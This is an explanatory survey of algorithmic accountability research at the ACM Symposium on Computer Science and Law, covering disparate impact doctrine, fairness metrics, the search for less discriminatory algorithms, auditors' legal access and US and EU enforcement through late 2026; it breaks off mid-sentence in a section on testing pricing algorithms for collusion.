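# Algorithmic accountability, auditing and fairness law at the ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law

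## The symposium and the legal ideas its accountability papers use

The ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law (CSLAW) is an academic conference for research that needs both computing and legal reasoning. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists, sponsors it. Its papers cover topics including copyright, encryption, privacy, election maps and the use of language models in legal work. A few in each volume concern algorithmic accountability, which is about how the law can hold employers, lenders and public agencies responsible for decisions that a computer program makes or influences. These papers address when such a program discriminates unlawfully, who may test it from outside, and what its operator has to explain or disclose. Most of their vocabulary comes from US discrimination law and statistics. Much of the debate they contribute to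 takes place in law reviews and at a larger meeting, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

### Five meetings

The proceedings of the first meeting, held at New York Law School in October 2019, contain no research papers. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists seven items on its page *CSLAW 2019*: opening remarks by the Yale computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum, three keynotes and three panels. ACM's call for entries to a student paper competition described the subject as computer science and law "broadly defined". The organizers mainly wanted to generate interest and develop agendas for research and teaching.

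Further events followed in 2020 and 2021. In September 2021 the organizers proposed a regular series and the ACM approved it, according to their welcome note in the next proceedings (ACM, 2022). The series then met in Washington in November 2022, Boston in March 2024 and Munich in March 2025, as listed in dblp's *Symposium on Computer Science and Law (CSLAW)*. It met in Berkeley in March 2026.

dblp lists 17 items in *CSLAW 2022*, 13 in *CSLAW 2024* and 15 in *CSLAW 2025*, for a total of 45. On a strict count, seven of them concern accountability. The three from 2022 cover trade-offs between privacy, fairness and accuracy (Aniket Kesari), neutrality in drawing electoral districts (Moon Duchin and Douglas Spencer), and a defendant's right to challenge secret police software (Dor Bitan and colleagues). In 2024, Talia Gillis wrote about the inputs to a decision model, and Samuel Judson and colleagues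 wrote about how to investigate a program's decisions. In 2025, Madelyne Xiao and colleagues wrote about anti-fraud laws that obstruct researchers, and Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas wrote about what counts as a less discriminatory algorithm. A looser count would add two papers on algorithmic collusion and one on randomness in machine learning, bringing the total to ten.

The 2026 volume is at least as long as the 2025 volume, which ended at page 205. *AppeaLLM* (Wais, Prior and Chen, 2026), a paper on predicting court decisions, runs from page 198 to page 209. A second Berkeley paper, which TUM (the Technical University of Munich) announced alongside it, also tests language models on legal reasoning. In 2025, three papers covered that subject and two covered accountability.

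### The word "and"

Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025), in *SoK*, explain that the symposium takes the "and" in its name to mean intersection, not union. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey; Daniel Weitzner, of MIT, chaired the 2022 meeting.) Under their rule, a paper must combine rigorous computer science with rigorous legal analysis, engage with the literature of both fields, and reach a result that neither field could reach alone. A paper that only applies machine learning to court opinions belongs at a machine-learning conference, and a legal analysis of a new technology with no computing in it belongs in a law journal. The 2022 call for papers already asked for this combination, so the rule seems to date from when the symposium began to publish research. The "broadly defined" field of 2019 was much wider.

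The rule excludes many papers, but it also admits some that a specialist venue might reject. Feigenbaum and Weitzner accept that the computing problem and the legal problem may each have a known solution, and that the open question may be whether the two solutions are compatible. Answering that question can be a paper's only new contribution. Their example is police access to encrypted data. A valid warrant gives an officer the legal right to search a device, so the legal question could be considered settled, but end-to-end encryption can still leave the officer with nothing readable. Many experts doubt that engineers could build a system that opens only for authorized searches without weakening encryption for everyone else, but nobody has proved it impossible. A definitive answer would belong at CSLAW whether it required new cryptography, new legal scholarship, or only a careful combination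 of what both fields already know.

Their account is partly promotional. Both writers helped found the series, and they address tenure committees and funders as well as authors. The contents lists suggest that the symposium applies their description somewhat loosely. Judging by titles alone, which is weak evidence, a scraper for privacy policies and a benchmark for legal search look more like tools for lawyers than joint arguments in computer science and law.

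Feigenbaum and Weitzner give ten papers as models. One of them, "Big Data's Disparate Impact" by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, is about discrimination by algorithms. It was published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, three years before the first symposium. Its argument requires some legal vocabulary, which a small hiring case can illustrate.

### A hiring example

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for the same kind of job, and the employer uses a program to choose 108 of them to interview. Sex is a protected characteristic, which means the law forbids basing certain decisions on it. The main federal statute for employment is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which also covers race, color, religion and national origin. Other statutes have different lists. The Fair Housing Act, for instance, adds disability and family status.

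*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), which compares two legal approaches to unfair lending, describes disparate treatment as basing a decision directly on a protected characteristic. An example is a program that takes points off because an applicant is a woman.

Now suppose that the program has no information about sex. It takes points off for long gaps in a work history, and in this pool more women than men have such gaps. The rule is neutral on its face and women still do worse under it. This is the territory of disparate impact, where a plaintiff need not show any intent to discriminate. A case goes through three steps, and the burden of proof changes hands between them:

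1. The plaintiff shows that a particular neutral practice, here the penalty for gaps, produces a disparity between the groups.
2. The employer then has to show "business necessity", meaning that the practice demonstrably relates to an important and legitimate aim, such as finding people who will do the job well.
3. If the employer manages that, the plaintiff can still win by proving that there was a less discriminatory alternative.

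*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) adds a condition to the last step. The employer must be able to find the alternative without undue hardship, and the alternative must serve the same goal. A short work test in place of the penalty might qualify if it picked 74 men and 34 women who did the job just as well. The plaintiff carries this burden, but only the employer has the program, the data and the engineers.

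In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact liability. Banks et al. (2026) report in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that the order directs federal agencies to stop using the doctrine "to the maximum degree possible", to reconsider pending cases that rely on it, and to explore whether federal law can override state versions. The order does not repeal any statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, where Congress codified it in 1991. Gillis and colleagues think that a real change for lending and housing would take new legislation or at least new regulations.

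### Measuring the disparity

The usual evidence at the first step is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the program selects. The table below gives the figures for the example, with extra rows for the case where the employer somehow knows who could do the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Selected | 80 | 28 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% |
| Able to do the job | 100 | 50 |
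| Able, but rejected | 30 | 25 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 50% |
| Unable, but selected | 10 | 3 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 6% |

The impact ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. In its guidance, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, treats a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of adverse impact. This is called the "four-fifths rule". With the work test, the rates would be 34% for women and 37% for men, and the ratio would be about 0.92.

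Besides a ratio below four-fifths, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which applies the EEOC standard to a vendor's hiring algorithm, requires the gap to be statistically significant, meaning that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in the example is just large enough, at about 2.04 standard errors on a standard test, where the customary threshold is 1.96. If eight of 20 men and three of 10 women had been selected, the ratio would have been 0.75, still under four-fifths, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

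When the vendor's data are pooled over all positions, every racial group's ratio stays above 0.8, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* argues that each position needs its own analysis because opposite disparities can cancel out in the total. For example, two jobs might each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. If the program selects 50 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 50 women for the second, the pooled ratio is 1.0, even though the ratio is 0.6 against women in the first job and 0.6 against men in the second. When many positions are tested separately, a few will show disparities by chance, so the paper also reports its results under a stricter threshold that corrects for the number of tests.

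A ratio under four-fifths does not prove a violation. The employer can still prevail at the business-necessity step.

Fairness metrics, such as the impact ratio, compare a system's decisions or errors across groups. Error-rate metrics compare its mistakes. The false negative rate is the share of able applicants whom the program rejects, and in the table it is 30% for men and 50% for women. The false positive rate, the share of unable applicants whom it selects, is lower for women. About the same share of the selected people in each group can do the job (70 of 80 men, 25 of 28 women), so a manager who meets only the people selected would see nothing wrong. Which of these numbers should matter is a legal and moral question that arithmetic cannot settle. An employer also rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have performed, so the false negative rate usually has to be estimated.

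The ability to compute these figures depends on access to the system and its data. In an internal audit, the employer or the program's developer does the testing and has the applications, the scores and perhaps later performance reviews. In an external audit, someone who neither built nor operates the system tests it. That person might submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the length of a career gap, and compare the results. Teaching slides from Penn HCI, at the University of Pennsylvania, describe such audits as drawing conclusions about a closed system "without inside access". An outsider can find a disparity this way, but it is much harder for them to show that a better model exists.

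### Barocas and Selbst as a test of the rule

Suppose, finally, that nobody wrote the penalty for career gaps and the program learned it from the employer's records of past hires and their supervisors' ratings. As Feigenbaum and Weitzner summarize their article, Barocas and Selbst start from the premise that machine learning does not remove human bias by itself, because the data often reflect the prejudices of earlier decision makers. If supervisors rated women lower for having taken leave, a model that predicts the ratings accurately will also rate such women lower.

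The article then applies the law to this technical fact. Business necessity depends on whether the practice relates to job performance, and a model trained to predict performance almost automatically meets that test. The defense therefore tends to succeed, even where the measure of performance is itself tainted. Repairing the model is also hard. An engineer could raise women's scores to offset the bias, but adjusting scores by sex may itself be disparate treatment. Computer science's remedy may not fit the law's aim, which is the sort of problem Feigenbaum and Weitzner have in mind when they say the "and" can be the research. Barocas and Selbst concluded that a cure would be "difficult technically, difficult legally, and difficult politically". They also found practical limits to what cleaning the data could achieve, and thought that the meanings of "discrimination" and "fairness" might need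 rethinking.

### FAccT and the traffic between the two

Most of that rethinking has not happened at CSLAW. FAccT is larger and draws on many more disciplines. The 2021 program from ACM FAccT offered three tutorials at the same hour: one on causal analysis of fairness, one on whether software can automate non-discrimination law, and one on power in political philosophy. Under the author guide from ACM FAccT (2026), reviewers apply the scholarly criteria of a paper's own area, so a purely statistical or purely sociological study can be accepted on its merits. CSLAW would accept neither. FAccT also lets authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, an option meant for fields such as law, where scholars publish mainly in journals.

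The debate over less discriminatory alternatives has moved back and forth between law reviews, FAccT and CSLAW. In 2024 Emily Black and colleagues argued, in a law review and at FAccT, that companies have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms before anyone sues them. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas formally defined "less discriminatory alternative" at CSLAW in 2025. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) addresses both the duty and what qualifies as such an alternative, and proposes a wider search across different families of models. Barocas, who co-wrote the 2016 article and the CSLAW paper, also co-wrote a 2026 FAccT paper with Black and others, which Upturn's *Across the Field* calls one of the first empirical accounts of how lenders test their own models for discrimination.

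## When an algorithm counts as discriminatory, and what a fairer alternative is

The simplest remedy for a discriminatory model is to remove race and sex from its data, but other inputs can carry some of the same information, as career gaps did for sex in the hiring example. An input that stands in for a protected characteristic is called a proxy. A lender cannot remove every proxy, because almost every useful input correlates with race to some extent. Some scholars have therefore proposed keeping the proxies and neutralizing them statistically.

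### Blinding a model

*Orthogonalizing Inputs* (Gillis, 2024), a CSLAW paper, tests this proposal. In training, the lender gives the model each past borrower's race along with income, debts and other inputs. If race were left out, the model would shift race's predictive power onto whatever correlates with it, such as the neighborhood. Including race is meant to give it a separate weight, so that the neighborhood's weight reflects only its own predictive power. When scoring applicants, the lender enters the same race for everyone, so the weight on race changes every score by the same amount. An earlier abstract of the project, *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021), explains the legal appeal, which is that the lender formally treats nobody differently because of race.

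Gillis predicted loan defaults from US mortgage records and from a German credit dataset using a lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a lasso often keeps one and drops the other, and a little noise in the data can change which it keeps. Her models varied in whether they selected the protected characteristic and how much weight they gave it.

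Suppose that 95% of group B and 5% of group A live in a certain district. Two training runs produce models that predict default about equally well, but one takes six points off only for belonging to group B, and the other takes six points off only for living in the district. When the lender enters the same group for everyone, the average gap in scores between the groups disappears under the first model but is still 5.4 points under the second. A lender who follows the method exactly could end up with either model.

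Gillis's deeper concern is that a lasso selects whichever inputs predict efficiently. Its weights do not measure how race relates to default, so there may be no separate race effect for the lender to remove. She doubts that discrimination law should keep relying on scrutiny of inputs, and argued this at greater length in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). The test covers only one type of model and two sources of data. A type of regression that spreads weight across correlated inputs might give steadier results.

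In *Blind Justice* (2022), Spencer and Duchin discuss the same hope in drawing electoral districts. A computer can draw maps without racial data, either by searching for the best map under some score or by sampling many maps to see what is typical. Lawyers can then use the typical map as a neutral baseline. But someone still has to decide how compact the districts should be and how many counties they may split, and the effect of those choices on minority voters depends on where those voters live. In *Models, Race, and the Law* (2021), Duchin and Spencer checked one proposed method of counting the districts in which minority voters have a real electoral opportunity. The method could produce any count from 34 to 51 for a single plan of the Texas House.

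The Supreme Court has since moved toward race-blindness. *Redistricting After Callais*, from the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, summarizes *Louisiana v. Callais* as holding that drawing congressional districts on the basis of race is unconstitutional. It compares Alabama's disputed maps with 100,000 maps that a computer drew using only traditional, race-blind criteria. The Texas result does not discredit this benchmark, because the instability came mostly from how the method measured opportunity, not from how it sampled maps. But the benchmark does raise the question of who chooses the criteria.

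### The argument for a duty to search

If inspecting an algorithm's inputs reveals little about whether it discriminates, a court can look at the outcomes and ask whether the firm could have avoided the disparity. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues base their case for that duty on this question.

Model multiplicity means that developers can often build many models with the same accuracy that make different predictions about individual people. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, help explain where this variety comes from. Training uses randomness, for instance in the model's starting values and the order in which it processes the data, so the same code and data yield a distribution of possible models. Some variation does not follow a known probability distribution,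 which makes it harder to analyze statistically.

The next premise is that equally accurate models can differ in disparity, because accuracy doesn't depend on who bears the mistakes. Two models might each misjudge 100 of 1,000 loan applicants, one mostly by rejecting women who would have repaid and the other mostly by rejecting men who would have repaid. A firm that never compares the disparities of its candidate models is very unlikely to end up with the one that has the smallest. The last premise is that the civil rights statutes already require firms to avoid unnecessary disparate impacts, and a disparity is unnecessary if the firm could have eliminated it without losing accuracy. Black and colleagues conclude that firms should have to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before anyone sues them.

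The last step is the most open to challenge. It turns the plaintiff's burden of finding an alternative into a duty the firm must meet in advance, which is more than courts have generally required. Black and colleagues also concede that "equal accuracy" is a shaky standard, because accuracy may not be a stable or reliable measure. They add that searching for an alternative does not excuse an algorithm that nobody should use at all.

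Firms worry that the search for a less discriminatory algorithm might never end, since one more training run could always turn up a slightly better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) formally defines a sufficient search and gives firms a procedure for showing that they have done one.

### Four limits on the search

The CSLAW paper on this subject appeared in 2025 as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, an earlier version, set out four limits, each of which a firm might use as a defense, and answered each one. They define an alternative as a model that is at least as useful to the firm and has a smaller gap in selection rates. For a lender, usefulness is

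U = (share of good applicants approved) − λ × (share of bad applicants approved),

where good applicants are those who would repay, and λ says how heavily the lender weighs bad loans.

#### Statistics

A firm has to choose its model before it sees its applicants. A plaintiff who sues afterwards can look for a model that would have produced a smaller gap between groups among those same applicants. Such a model almost always exists in hindsight, so a court that accepted it as proof would find against nearly every firm. The court could instead judge both sides only on the data the firm had during development, but the plaintiff could then offer a model that had memorized those data and would do badly on new applicants.

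Laufer and colleagues propose a standard of reasonable search instead. If a firm retrains the same kind of model many times, it should pick the version that does best on its stated balance of usefulness and disparity. The firm doesn't have to predict the future, but a plaintiff may ask whether its data resembled the people it went on to judge. A firm that trained a model on data from one country and deployed it in another would have to justify that choice.

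They tried a simple search of this kind. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, drew up to 100 at a time, kept the one with the smallest gap between men and women on one part of the data, and tested that version on another part. They repeated the procedure 2,000 times. The table gives the results for draws of 100 versions on the Adult dataset, which contains 32,561 census records from 1994 and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000. Changes are relative to the average version.

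| Model and search | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in usefulness | How often the choice was truly the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new random seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

The search narrowed the gap in every row, and the random forests also became slightly more useful. But the random forests had the widest gap of the three model types and improved the least. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records and a small initial gap, no reduction was statistically significant. The model chosen for that dataset was truly the best between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick.

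The last column matters legally because a firm that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to have been fairer. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing firms merely for considering and rejecting a fairer model.

#### Mathematics

Some combinations of accuracy and equality are impossible. Suppose 600 loan applicants belong to group A, where 50% would repay, and 400 to group B, where 30% would. A perfectly accurate model approves 300 people in A and 120 in B, so the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. Wrongly approving someone in B narrows this gap by 1/400, while wrongly rejecting someone in A narrows it by only 1/600. Equalizing the rates therefore takes 80 errors in B or 120 in A, and no mixture takes fewer than 80, so accuracy can be at most 92% when approval rates are equal.

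The general result puts this in terms of usefulness. An alternative with no gap can match the firm's model only if that model's usefulness is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group who would repay. With λ = 1, the example gives 1 − (400/580) × 0.2, or about 0.86.

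A firm whose model is 80% accurate makes 200 errors, well over the 80 that equality requires, so it cannot use this limit as a defense. Even a firm with 96% accuracy could not justify the whole gap, because its 40 errors would be enough to cut the gap from 20 points to 10. The calculation assumes that the lender can tell exactly who would repay. It does not prove that a workable model with 80% accuracy and no gap exists, and the plaintiff would still have to show that from real data.

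The cheapest way to achieve equality also depends on which costs the lender counts. If a bad loan costs more than one and a half times as much as a missed good one, rejecting 120 creditworthy people in A is cheaper than making 80 bad loans in B.

#### Computing time

Deciding whether any less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, even with complete information. A fast general method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof turns subset sum, the known hard problem of finding some numbers in a list that add up to zero, into a lending problem.

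For each positive number in the list 5, −2, −3 and 4, the proof creates twice that many people in group A, all with the same features. For each negative number, it creates twice the number's absolute value in group B, again with the same features. All of these people would repay. The model has to treat people with the same features alike. The firm's current model approves only one person, an extra member of group A who isn't created from the list. The proof also adds applicants who would never repay, to make the groups equal in size.

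The other profiles contain even numbers of people, so a model can reduce the gap below one person only by approving equal numbers of people from A and B. Approving the profiles for 5, −2 and −3 does this because 5 − 2 − 3 = 0, which corresponds to ten people from each group. Finding a fairer model therefore amounts to solving the subset sum problem.

This is a weak defense for a firm. NP-completeness does not show that a search needs exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the NP-complete logic problem 3-SAT does, but OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It is still unknown whether a fast general method exists. The hard cases also involve very large head counts. The 600 and 400 applicants above allow only 601 × 401 = 241,001 possible pairs of approval totals,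 and given each profile's chance of repayment, a computer could work out the most useful model for every pair.

Laufer and colleagues respond to this limit with an approximation algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It can miss a less discriminatory alternative only when the firm's gap is already within a small chosen factor of the smallest possible gap, a difference a court might consider trivial. They also cite *Less Discriminatory Alternatives* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024), a fair lending paper that uses an optimization program to find alternatives among linear models while capping both kinds of error. Laufer and colleagues think that, in practice, a firm that misses a good alternative is more likely to have lacked information than computing power.

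#### Borrowers' welfare

An alternative model can satisfy the lender and close the gap in approvals but still harm the people it is supposed to help. In the paper's example, scaled to 1,000 people in each group, the original model approves all 1,000 people in the advantaged group and 300 in the disadvantaged group. The alternative refuses everyone with a particular profile, 900 people of whom half would repay. It approves 200 people in each group, so the disadvantaged group gets 100 fewer approvals than before.

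The gap is gone. If the lender weighs bad loans at λ = 2, usefulness rises from 0.16 to 0.33. If borrowers weigh them at 0.5, because a loan is worth a lot to them even at some risk, their welfare falls from 0.79 to 0.41, and 100 people in the disadvantaged group have lost their loans. (The published proof attaches these two weights to the opposite parties, but the example only works this way round.)

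The remedy is to require that an alternative also leave borrowers no worse off. A lender does not need to know the exact weight, λ, because an alternative that is better at both ends of a plausible range of λ is better everywhere in between. The formula suits lending more than hiring, because a job applicant may gain from an offer even if they are not the right choice.

### Enforcement in late 2026

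US lenders already do something like this. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that financial institutions have run algorithmic fairness programs under fair lending law for decades, and it examines how the law's design shaped them. That record makes it hard to argue that such testing is unworkable. It is weaker evidence about whether firms would keep testing without pressure from regulators, and federal regulators have been withdrawing.

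In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, according to Banks et al. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact rule in July 2026 and now treats a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes the final rule in which the health department has followed by eliminating disparate impact.

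In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact cases too, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. This matters for lending because regulators had recently tried consumer-protection law as another way to fight algorithmic discrimination, an approach that Gillis and colleagues compared with disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

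The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the group that helps represent them.

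The trade commission reasoned that claims without discriminatory intent exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Supporters of the doctrine reply that intent is a poor test for software. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, on a civil rights coalition's website, accepts that automated underwriting could widen access to credit, for instance by using cash-flow data, but argues that AI systems can pick up discrimination from their training data and from how people design and deploy them.

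The search for alternatives raises this conflict. A model picked from 100 candidates need not use race or sex to judge applicants, but the firm picked it by comparing results for each group. Black and colleagues would call that avoiding unnecessary harm, while a judge who reads the Constitution as requiring colorblindness might call it a decision based on race. Banks et al. consider that reading the longer-term threat because it could invalidate laws that require or even permit a response to unequal outcomes, and a later president could not reverse it.

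Private lawsuits continue, including one that Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, 2026).

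Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge found this "odd" coming from a California company. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she warned the argument would expose Workday to the laws of every state. The ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether the software discriminates.

Colorado shows how hard it has been for a state to fill the gap. Its AI Act banned "algorithmic discrimination", and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court in April 2026. On May 14 the state replaced the act with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes a federal proposal in July that singled out the ban even after its repeal. Mills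 (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended.

The state's attorney general published draft rules for the new statute in October and said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Business groups find that promise too vague to plan around. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply and a chance to correct violations. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations want stronger rules.

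### European law

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, much as US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest indirect discrimination, the employer or lender must show that the practice serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. It is hard to show that a practice is necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. A defendant in the EU therefore has to address alternatives as part of its justification, whereas in the US the plaintiff has to produce one.

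The EU's AI Act adds duties for providers of certain systems, including examining training data for bias. In *It's complicated* (2025), Kristof Meding compares these duties with discrimination law and with the fairness metrics of computer science. He finds that most of the act's non-discrimination provisions apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and credit scoring. The act regulates both the data going into these systems and the results coming out, but Meding considers the requirements inconsistent and questions whether some are computationally feasible.

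## Who may test a system from outside, and what a test can show

All of these rules depend on somebody finding the disparity. If the operator does not look, or keeps what it finds to itself, outsiders such as academics, journalists and regulators have to find it. An external auditor needs legal permission to run a test, access to the system or its data, and a test whose result matters legally. Auditors rarely have all three. EU law gives researchers a right to data from large platforms, but not from most employers or lenders. Two CSLAW papers describe a rigorous test for price collusion that would need a new legal rule to support it. New York City already requires a test of hiring software, but the test reveals little about discrimination.

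### Permission to test

In the CSLAW paper *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) explain that many research methods depend on deception. Researchers may open "sock puppet" accounts for invented people to see how a platform treats different users. One team ran eight of them on Twitter to see how the platform changed the mix of sources in each timeline. Another team posed as an advertiser on Facebook and placed job ads to measure bias in who saw them. It advertised only real openings, to limit the harm to people who clicked. Researchers have also sent "secret shoppers" to look for doctors under insurance plans, and altered photocopies of identity documents to test how companies check them. The invented job applications in the hiring example would be a similar deception.

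For years researchers' main legal worry was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. They feared that giving a website a false name, against its terms of service, might be a crime. Christian Sandvig, other academics and a media outlet challenged the act on free speech grounds. In 2018 a federal court in Washington, D.C. found that they had a First Amendment interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to target websites". In 2020 it dismissed the case because it concluded that the act did not cover what they planned to do, so there was no final ruling on whether the Constitution protects such audits.

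In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*. The Court held that people entitled to use a computer do not break the law merely by using it for a purpose its owner dislikes. A year later, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

Violating a platform's terms of service is still a breach of contract. The platform can sue, though the damages are usually close to zero if the research did not harm the site. It can also close the researcher's accounts, and the researcher can do little about it. Meta did this to a group at New York University that was studying its political advertising.

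Fraud law is a separate risk because it concerns the lie itself. Federal wire fraud requires a material deception, an intent to defraud, an interstate communication (some courts accept any message sent over the internet) and a scheme that would take money or property from the victim. The Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can be property, so someone who lies to learn how a company's algorithm works may meet the last condition even if they make no money from it. Because fraud can also be a crime, prosecutors could use it against research they dislike. Xiao and colleagues imagine a state that requires websites to check ages and then prosecutes the people who show that the checks don't work.

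The size of this risk is unclear. The best-known case cited did not involve an audit. Prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz with wire fraud for disguising his computer while he downloaded articles from the JSTOR archive. Case law on undercover journalism gives auditors some reassurance. In *Desnick v. ABC*, an appeals court rejected a fraud claim against reporters partly because a scheme to expose bad practices "is not a fraudulent scheme". Other courts have been less lenient, and it is unclear how the law treats lies told only to a machine.

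Xiao and colleagues recommend asking for permission where feasible, while watching for vendors who try to steer the research. They advise researchers to use no more deception than the study needs and to avoid obtaining anything of value. That means paying the normal price for a paid service and, where possible, designing the test to reveal only whether the system would have let them in. A fake ID should be convincing only within the test. Ethical review does not replace legal advice, and a graduate student on a visa has more to lose than a tenured professor.

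This advice suits a test of age checks better than a test for discrimination. An auditor of a hiring program wants to know how it treats different applicants, and the company might well call that information confidential.

### Access to platform data

Klinger recalls that before the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers depended on platforms that shared data voluntarily, often only for a time, or on colleagues who could get around the restrictions by scraping. Article 40 of the act gives researchers a legal right to data. It covers services that the European Commission has designated as very large because they reach 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. LinkedIn is covered, but a bank that scores loan applicants is not, because it isn't a platform.

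*Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers data that are already public, such as posts. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need. Their research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Article 40(4) lets "vetted" researchers request data that are not public, such as moderation records or logs of what users saw. These researchers must meet the same conditions and belong to a research institution. The second route is more useful for studying discrimination, because public posts don't show who saw a job ad.

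Vetted researchers have been able to apply for access to platform data since October 29, 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). The first decisions were due in February 2026. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* warns that platforms have far more resources than universities, and that without strong enforcement researchers would still have only "independence by permission".

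Enforcement began with the public-data route. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* reports that the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act. The Commission found that X had used narrow eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas for researchers. Its other complaints concerned X's blue checkmarks and advertising. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision establishes that platforms cannot use prices to restrict research, reject people for their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. This removes a risk for researchers who qualify that their American colleagues still face, but it does not give anyone a right to open fake accounts.

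The Commission approved X's plan to comply in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The fine is still in dispute, and the US government has said it will join the court challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In August the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of platforms and ChatGPT to its list of search engines, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). Researchers can now also use Article 40 to seek data about a chatbot.

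### Testing prices for collusion

Researchers who have the data also need a measure to apply to it, and Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose one for pricing algorithms in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. In simulations, some of these algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communication between sellers. US courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they find illegal collusion, so this behavior may be lawful no matter how much more consumers pay.

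The proposal rests on a familiar fact about cartels. Each member could earn more, at least for the moment, by undercutting the others. A seller that keeps passing up such gains is not responding to the market in its own interest. Calibrated regret measures how much profit it passed up:

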